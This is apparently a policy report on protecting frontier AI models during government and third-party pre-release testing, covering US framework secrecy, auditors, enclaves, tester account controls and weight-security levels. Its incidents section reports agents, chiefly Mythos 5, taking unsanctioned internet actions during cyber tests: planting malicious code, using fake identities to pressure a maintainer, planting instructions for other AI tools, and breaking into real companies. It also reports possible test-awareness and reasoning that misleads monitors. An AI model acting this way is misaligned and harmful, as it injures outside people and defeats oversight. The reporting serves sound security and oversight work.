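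They also don't specify who hosts the model. "Stored" might mean that the government holds the weights, but it could also mean that they sit in a secure part of the developer's own data center. Keeping the weights with the developer would be safer as long as its security was at least as good as the government's.

Under either arrangement, security staff could check the logs for a tester who seemed to log in at three in the morning, or from two cities within an hour. AISI would rather companies did not log what its testers do, so one compromise would be to record who connected, when and from where, but not what they asked. This would help investigators find a stolen account without revealing secret test questions to the developer. It would be less useful for catching an insider who logged in normally but sent unusual prompts.

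Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This probably helps security a little, because the government sees fewer early versions and a thief who stole test results would have less time to benefit from them before the public could try the model. It makes much less difference to the security of the weights, which the developer would continue to guard after release.

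The review would also be less secure because officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge. They may catch problems that one office would miss, but more people would have access to the model or its results, and it might be harder to tell who was responsible for protecting them. In September, Axios' sources said it was still unclear who would review the models or have access to them.

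The final version also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. A requirement that the government privately tell a developer about a breach would do more to protect a model under review, but published accounts do not mention one.

The framework is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of government court filings. It has to cover definitions and the review process as well as security, which leaves little room for detailed technical requirements. Officials may have put those in other documents or may expect to negotiate them with each company.

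### The dispute over secrecy

The order makes the benchmarks secret but doesn't require the framework to be. In early August, an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Reports the next day, including Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, said the White House did not plan to publish the text at all. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), defenders of the decision cited national security and said the framework was still changing.

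Critics of the secrecy come from both the left and the right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Industry figures told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. In September, more than two dozen organizations asked in a letter for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the biggest companies, whose staff had seen the text when most smaller rivals had not.

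Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made a narrower objection. He told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the program works. A developer who knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a foreign state could learn from them which hacking skills worry the NSA most. Publishing a rule that testers must log every access would help an attacker much less. The US government publishes the security standards for most of its own civilian computer systems, and NIST writes many of them.

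The nonprofit Protect Democracy first requested the complete framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued on September 1, also seeking the names of participating companies and the government's legal authority for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later, Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly".

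On October 30, the government refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims when it covered the refusal a week later.

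The government cited the act's first exemption, which protects properly classified information, as one ground for withholding the framework. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified some or all of the text later or the official was speaking imprecisely. The government also claimed exemptions for its internal deliberations and for information protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law.

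The case for secrecy is stronger for most of the other records. Twenty-eight of the 30 are messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early. The government says it chose the names from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing them would show hackers which organizations had an unreleased model, and some would be easier to break into than the developer. Critics could accept that and still ask for the rules officials use to choose partners.

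*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes publishing those rules. Mingyan Liu wants NIST to write public criteria for trusted partners, and objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She suggests that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Adding a checker would make mistakes more likely to be caught, but it would also give one more institution sensitive information to protect.

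Outsiders don't know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments, which matters a great deal to AISI.

The critics have the better argument about the security terms. The government could publish the rules on storage, vetting and breach notice while keeping its benchmarks, system locations and partners' names secret. Companies that missed the August meeting could then judge whether their models would be safe, and outside experts could point out weaknesses before a spy found them.

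### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

Another group of outsiders may soon need access to the same models. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business (xAI in some reports, SpaceX in others). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for several layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess them, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

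The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

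How much access the auditors will need depends on what they check. An auditor can review policies and interview staff without touching a model. But testing whether a filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack requires sending it such requests, and a thorough auditor might also want the filter's scores and a version of the model with the filter off. Those are among the most sensitive things companies have shared with CAISI and AISI. Auditors might also ask for CAISI's findings about the same controls, which would put copies of government test results on private computers.

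Hurel and colleagues at RUSI had private evaluators in mind when they rated the risks, so their ratings fit private auditors better than government institutes. A firm that audits several of the six companies would be an especially attractive target, since one break-in could expose the weaknesses of several leading models. The companies could reduce the danger by having auditors work on company premises and leave their notes there. The reported terms of the accord don't include that precaution or any other rule for protecting models from auditors' mistakes.

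### Compulsory access in Europe and the British debate

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do this when the information a company provides isn't enough to show whether it is following the law, or when the Commission needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

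Article 78 of the same law requires the officials to protect trade secrets and source code, have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. "Adequate" is about as vague as the American order's "appropriate", but a company can read the European duties before it hands anything over. The act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, which Axios contrasted with the gap in the American framework. However, the Commission's power is mainly for investigating models on the European market, and it does not create a routine program of tests before release.

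Britain has considered making pre-deployment testing a legal requirement. Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on July 8 but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek. The debate became more urgent later that month, when AI agents took unauthorized actions during AISI's cyber tests. By August the government had not committed to a law.

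A law would have to define what the companies must hand over. eWeek noted that this could be only the underlying model, or also the agent built from it, with its tools, passwords and permission to run programs. AISI would learn more about what the product might do in the world by testing the full agent, but an intruder who took over the test would also get a more capable system, already connected to its tools.

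Compulsory testing would weaken one protection that companies have now. A developer who thinks AISI's security is inadequate can currently withhold a model until that security improves. Under a legal duty to share, the developer would need another protection, such as an independent inspector or a right to keep the weights on its own servers. Parliament could write those protections into the law, along with rules on deletion and breach notice, and would have to do so in public.

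## How can a model be tested without exposing it?

To keep its test questions private, a government tester needs a copy of the model. Otherwise, it has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the weights are kept. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes outside tests have historically forced this choice. Their company, Google, has tried a third option, which puts the model and the questions together in a machine that neither side can look inside.

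### Who hosts the model

In the usual arrangement, the developer hosts the model and the tester queries it through an API. The developer's computers have to read each question to answer it, so the tester relies on a promise that nobody will save the questions or train a model on them. If the government hosts a copy of the model, the questions never leave the government's network, but the developer has to trust the government's computers and staff with the weights. A third arrangement uses a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the people who run the machine.

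| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | The developer | The tester and the developer | The developer, to ignore the questions; the tester, to protect its account |
| Government hosts a copy | The developer and the government | The government | The government's security staff and everyone with access to the machine |
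| Secure enclave | The developer, plus a temporary encrypted copy in the enclave | The tester | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine |

Governments seem to rarely host the models they test. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep its test questions secret. Some evaluators get weights for other work, such as studying activations, but they tend to work for the developer or have close ties to it.

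Giving the government a copy of a model's weights creates a second place they can be stolen from. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, even though the government's security is as good as the developer's. If the government deletes its copy after a 30-day review, the extra risk falls from 4.75 percentage points to about 0.4. A developer that agrees to government hosting should therefore care a great deal about the deletion date.

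### Why governments hide their questions

A good question about weapons can reveal what its author knows. If a government asks a model how to get past a particular problem in growing a pathogen, a reader can guess that this problem has stopped people before. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives secret information about bioweapons as an example of what an evaluator might need to keep from a model's owner. When the developer hosts the model, a thief who breaks into the developer's systems could also find the government's questions, so this arrangement moves some of the risk of theft onto the government.

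Test questions also become unreliable once a model has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A company can cause this by accident, for example by saving a tester's conversations and later including them in training data. It could also do so on purpose, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a dishonest company might train a model to behave safely only on particular tests.

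Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce these risks, and companies have used both for years. But a tester can't easily check that a company kept its promise. That may be acceptable for ordinary questions, but officials who handle classified material usually can't rely on a company's word.

### How an enclave works

An enclave runs on a modified version of an ordinary server chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts all of the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown. The server's owner can turn the enclave off but shouldn't be able to read its contents.

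The tester first writes a program that feeds questions to the model and collects the answers, then tests it on a fake model and fake questions in the same format as the real ones. Both sides then read and approve the program. The developer wants to be sure that it doesn't copy the weights, and the tester wants to be sure that the software running the model doesn't save the questions.

Next, the hardware attests to which software has loaded. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints. Each side compares them with the fingerprints it expects, which it can compute by building the same software from public source code. Each side also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

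The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions only after this step. The signed report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and each side uses this key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Once the enclave has the weights and questions, it runs the approved program, sends the results to the people the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

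The method is harder to use when the code is secret too. A developer may not want a government to read the software that runs its best model, but the government can't approve software it hasn't read. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code. The system confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tester can still be confident that the model isn't passing on the test questions, even without seeing how it works.

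Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed and outsiders can't rebuild them and compare fingerprints. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the company running the server would have to work together to cheat. That is reassuring for two companies testing a chatbot, but a government worried about another country's intelligence service would also want to know who could put pressure on the manufacturer.

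### The trials with OpenMined

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried the method with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small experiment in which neither the model nor the data was secret. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. AISI provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models.

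A researcher at AISI or Anthropic could propose a test after looking at mock versions of the model and data. Staff on each side separately reviewed the test's code and the rules for its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. They could check the enclave's attestation before approving the test, and they could see everything that had happened in the project in a shared log.

Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent waiting for the files to move, the test to run and the results to come back. Beers and Toner put the running time at under two hours, a looser but consistent figure. Neither figure is much of a guide to how long a real test would take, since five questions and a tiny model are hardly any work for an H100.

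The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a test and enforce the agreement with hardware, but not that the method works for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the trial's organizers warned that the timing of those exchanges could reveal secrets about the model. They listed these leaks as a problem that still needed research, so Beers and Toner seem too optimistic in thinking that the basic research was done and that scaling up was a matter of engineering.

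Two years later, OpenMined's software protected both sides' real secrets in a model test for the first time. In pilots that Google announced in August 2026, outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, which makes benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or answers.

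The AVERI pilot still used only one H100, and it depended on Google more than the design should require. Google's engineers couldn't remove all of the company's private code in time, so AVERI accepted some software that it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI relied on the company whose model it was testing for both the machine and the proof that it could be trusted. A government with classified questions would probably want a different cloud and its own way to check the attestation signatures.

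Other organizations are working on similar systems. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and a design that Anthropic has published. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. For now, the legal and engineering work may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Enclaves slow the chips by less than 5 percent, but lawyers have to write the agreements and engineers have to review the code.

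### What enclaves don't protect

In the fall of 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on enclaves. The last of them, called TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attack requires physical access to the server, but it is cheap. It also undermines attestation, so a compromised machine could pass for a safe one.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that keeping secrets from someone with physical access is exactly what people want an enclave for. An enclave can still make things much harder for a remote hacker, but it is a weaker defense against a technician in the server room.

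The two sides must again decide who hosts the machine. A spy on the staff of a government building might get at the weights, and an employee at the developer's data center might get at the test questions. The two sides could instead put the server in a third party's building and have guards from both watch it. That would be expensive, but probably not compared with training a frontier model.

Enclaves also don't protect the answers once they leave the enclave. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, and a government would have to decrypt anything it wanted an expert to read. A thief could still steal those transcripts from the government's computers. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for the developer to spot misuse, as a promise not to keep logs does.

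Some tests don't suit this method. A fixed list of questions is easy to approve in advance, but an expert who spends two weeks probing a model keeps changing direction, which makes approval harder. Testing for that long is also harder because, as Charnock and colleagues note, enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once. An agent that is supposed to use the internet needs an outside connection, which enclaves are designed to restrict.

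Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of advanced hacking models safer, because the enclave would halt if a model altered the software around it. That would require checking the software repeatedly during the test, but the method they describe fingerprints each layer as it loads, so it might miss a later change.

### One tester's account, from creation to closure

Since enclaves are still experimental, ordinary controls on testers' accounts matter more for now. Hurel and colleagues list controls for the main risks in their matrix. Suppose a biologist at a government institute needs to spend three weeks probing a helpful-only model.

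The institute vets a tester before she gets an account. Vetting is the main defense against an insider, who already has permission to see the material. The developer checks the institute's security, then creates an account that gives her access to only the model and functions she needs. If her work doesn't involve fine-tuning, the account doesn't allow it, so a thief who takes over the account can't fine-tune the model either. To guard against distillation, the developer can cap the number of prompts and watch for long runs of systematic questions.

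The tester logs in with a password and a hardware key, a small device plugged into her computer. Someone who tricks her into typing the password on a fake website still can't get in. The device won't help if an attacker already controls her computer, and it can't protect automated tests that run overnight, when nobody is there to plug it in. Those tests use access keys stored on a server. The developer could make these keys expire within hours and accept them only from the institute's network.

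Her workspace is a no-export environment, which lets her read the model's answers but not download them or copy them to another machine. This stops an intruder from taking her transcripts in bulk and prevents her from leaving them in an open folder by mistake, but she could still photograph the screen. If she had access to the weights, this kind of environment would be one of the main barriers to copying them.

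Session logs can show what a thief saw, though they don't block the theft. They are more useful if different people review the logs and grant access, because a corrupt administrator who did both could approve an accomplice's account and ignore what it did. Charnock and colleagues recommend separating these duties, as companies in other industries do for their auditors.

The biologist finds a jailbreak in her second week. The agreement might require her to tell the developer within a set number of hours, so that it can fix the flaw before anyone steals her notes.

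The account expires automatically on the last day. A forgotten account is useful to a thief because its owner isn't there to notice strange activity. The institute then goes through a closing checklist and deletes the transcripts, so a hacker who breaks in a year later won't find them. The testers may want the old answers when they check a disputed result or compare the next model, so they could keep the scores and delete most of the answers, or move the few they need to a more secure network.

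Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and both sides responsible for most of the rest. That division works when the tester uses the developer's systems, but less well when a government uses its own computers. In July 2026, AISI ran its cyber tests in its own research environment, where a developer would have to negotiate for a no-export workspace or access to the logs.

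### How secure a government host would need to be

RAND, an American research organization, produced the most widely used scale for judging how well someone protects a model's weights. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that they identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which attackers could use each one.

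A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs. The talk *Security* describes SL3 as protection against more advanced cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a priority target of a state's hackers. SL2 and SL4 fall in between. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines SL5 more precisely, as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. These institutions have a state's resources, and their expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

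A government that hosted an unreleased frontier model would probably need SL5, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in other countries' networks is worth a major operation to steal it. A lower level might be enough for an ordinary model, since a capable state won't use its best people and tools on most of its targets. The "high-security environments" in press accounts of the American framework don't correspond to any level on the scale, so the term is little help in judging whether a model would be safe there.

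SL5 is very hard to reach. In 2024, the RAND team considered it "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers, according to SecurityWeek. Some of the necessary measures could take five years, including completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts the weights for use without letting the decrypted copy out. The SL5 standard aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because organizations have to plan those years ahead.

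One advantage of government hosting is that a government can run its copy on a network with no outside connection, whereas a developer has to connect its models to the internet to serve customers. This removes the internet connection that made the problem look unsolvable to the RAND team in 2024. Insiders and tampered hardware would still be a danger, and testers couldn't use that network to see what an agent does on the open internet. Until a government can show that its system is close to SL5, keeping the weights with the developer is the safer choice for most tests, if only because it avoids making another copy.

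Weights are also easier to guard than knowledge. A later RAND report applies a similar scale to the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Much of what testers learn about a developer's safeguards is hard to contain for the same reason.

Britain has a research program on the missing technology. On January 29, 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked companies and researchers how to protect weights and other sensitive data in large computing systems. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists eight possible research areas. They include confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, that better resists indirect leaks such as those from timing, and attestation that covers the weights and an agent's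 components as well as the software.

The list also includes tighter control of what passes between secure and less secure systems, which might let a tester get answers out of an isolated network without giving a thief a way to remove the weights. Another area is monitoring the fast connections inside a data center, which an intruder who had taken over one machine might use to try to reach the next. Officials planned to use the responses to choose research priorities and design pilots in a controlled environment, and were not yet buying anything.

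They also asked which protections an operator could add to an existing system and which it would have to build in from the start. The answer matters to AISI because its existing research environment holds many models that belong to others. The program counts the actions of autonomous agents among the ways a system's security could fail. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the NCSC was helping AISI tighten the security of its own test systems by October.

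## What has gone wrong so far?

None of the incident reports that AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and private testers published in 2026 describes anyone stealing a model through a government tester. In the main incident they describe at a government institute, AI agents attacked outsiders during a test.

The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of good security, partly because there have been few tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and Hurel and colleagues say AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If those 70 or so tests were independent and each carried a 1 percent chance of a theft, there would be about an even chance of completing all of them without one. The testers also don't seem to have held the models' weights, so their record is little help in judging how well they would guard a copy.

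Some thefts may also never become public. Victims don't always notice them, and Hurel and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse and exploitation of models. A government that discovers a spy in its network may want to watch the spy for a while before saying anything, and it might never mention a theft from a classified test.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

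The test that went wrong compared two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. Seven models attempted capture-the-flag challenges, with 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

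Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit software, after concluding that the practice network got its software from there. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer caught it. The agent also sent people malicious files and planted instructions where other AI coding tools might read and follow them. One agent left public notes explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that several cases had come close to causing it.

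On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

Nobody stole a model, and no agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed-off environment that separates a test from the tester's other systems. AISI itself had opened the internet connection, and it said the agents did not attack AISI's systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a later press account, says that Anthropic studied eight other runs and found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the password of "the evaluation computer" in six of them. This is consistent with AISI's statement if that computer was the agent's own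 isolated machine.

The incident is still relevant to theft, because a thief inside a test system needs a way to send data out and time to do it unnoticed. The agents had an open connection and up to three days. The alert came only because one of them used Tor, and AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behavior sooner. AISI responded within an hour of the alert, which is soon enough to interrupt a 22-hour transfer of a model's weights but far too late to stop someone copying transcripts.

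The open connection could also have let someone in. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that anyone outside contacted the server. But a spy could use an opening like that to get into a tester's systems, especially if the staff didn't know it existed.

OpenAI's account also shows that different companies' models can interact during testing. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access key that another lab's agent had left in public view. OpenAI says it heard about the incident from AISI on August 3, six days after the alert and one day before AISI told the public. AISI spent part of that time reviewing the 122 runs, which may explain the delay, but a developer whose model had been stolen would want to know within hours.

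### What AISI blamed and what it changed

Some of the test's instructions mistakenly prohibited the agent from using a network it needed for the intended solution, so breaking the rules could seem like the only way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this mistake. The mistake can't fully explain these attempts, because AISI found similar behavior in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

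AISI also pointed to the agents' persistence and to gaps in its instructions. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The same delay could also leave models exposed to theft, because an unchanged network that was secure enough for last year's models may not be secure enough for this year's.

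AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time, new monitoring would watch tests as they ran and be able to block an agent, and test designers would assume that a model might exceed its instructions. By October 1, AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Limits on outgoing connections and live monitoring should also help against human thieves. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough", as quoted in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

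iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behavior that nobody had noticed at the time.

Follow-up research gave testers another reason to rely on network controls. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Software that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore be misled.

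Newer models behaved much better in these follow-up tests. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the models had recognized a test and become more careful. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, was due to review the incident independently, but in late October XenoSpectrum still described that review as upcoming.

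### The contractor's open connection

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, but the security company Irregular, which builds hacking tests for AI companies, did so by mistake. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organizations' systems during tests that Irregular had misconfigured.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found less serious ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which a model reached the internet and broke into real systems, although the model had been told it had no internet access.

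In four of those runs, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

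These incidents are strong evidence that the absence of known breaches proves little. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two victims it reached had not noticed. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff came across its transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had missed a break-in for about seven months, even though it had every reason to watch its models and had the transcripts all along. A spy who copied a few files from a tester would leave much less evidence.

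On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, in which a model had attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Within days, Nolan relayed a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside service and made unauthorized changes. One contractor's mistake had therefore affected three competing developers.

The companies and Irregular described the open connection as a misconfiguration, and Anthropic also blamed a misunderstanding between the two sides. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said the connection was there to make the tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Under either explanation, a developer and its tester had different ideas about what the test machines could connect to. In response, Anthropic paused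 outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to the radio station WDEZ.

These cases are limited evidence about government testing. Irregular is a private contractor, and the models were reaching out to other people's systems, whereas a thief would be trying to reach the model. Anthropic says its tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. However, government testers work with the same models and can make the same kind of configuration mistake.

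### The stolen key at METR

METR has encountered human attackers twice, and these incidents resemble the threat to government testers more closely than anything the agents did. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the control page with AI help, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for the key to METR's account with an AI company, and the agent provided it.

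The attacker used the key for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 of model use. According to METR (2026), nobody noticed because its staff were used to tests that consume huge amounts of computing and produce strange error messages, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived. There was also no way to put a spending limit on the key. A government institute running thousands of automated questions could easily miss the same kind of misuse.

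This key gave access only to models that the public could already use. METR keeps keys for unreleased models, and for models without their normal safeguards, behind stricter barriers. Those barriers seem to have worked, since the researcher had no access to those keys.

In May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included outputs from restricted models by mistake. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tested the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the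 flaw or read anything private.

METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security, moved its public website onto separate systems and started using keys that expire sooner. METR has been unusually frank about the attacks, and testers that have published nothing may be no more secure. The attacks show that criminals now consider a tester worth hacking, and a foreign intelligence service would have more patience and better tools.

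Anthropic was also investigating claims of unauthorized access to Mythos itself, according to an April security briefing from Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The briefing does not specify which version of the model was involved, and it does not confirm that a break-in occurred or that anyone got in through a vendor. If someone did get in through a vendor, the case would be a closer parallel to government testing than METR's stolen key, because Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organizations.

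### Model weights that leaked from approved users

The best-known leak of a model's weights began with a program for trusted outsiders. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let approved researchers download the weights. Within about a week, someone posted them on BitTorrent, a network where users share files directly with each other.

LLaMA was easy to copy. Its largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer them in just under three hours. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protections.

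In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

Both leaks came from people who had permission to hold a copy, but neither is a good guide to how often a government tester would leak a model. Meta gave copies of LLaMA to many researchers and could not supervise their computers, whereas an institute might keep a single copy on an isolated machine. The public found out about the LLaMA leak almost immediately because the people who shared the model wanted everyone to have it, but a state that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret.

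### State hackers in the departments that host testers

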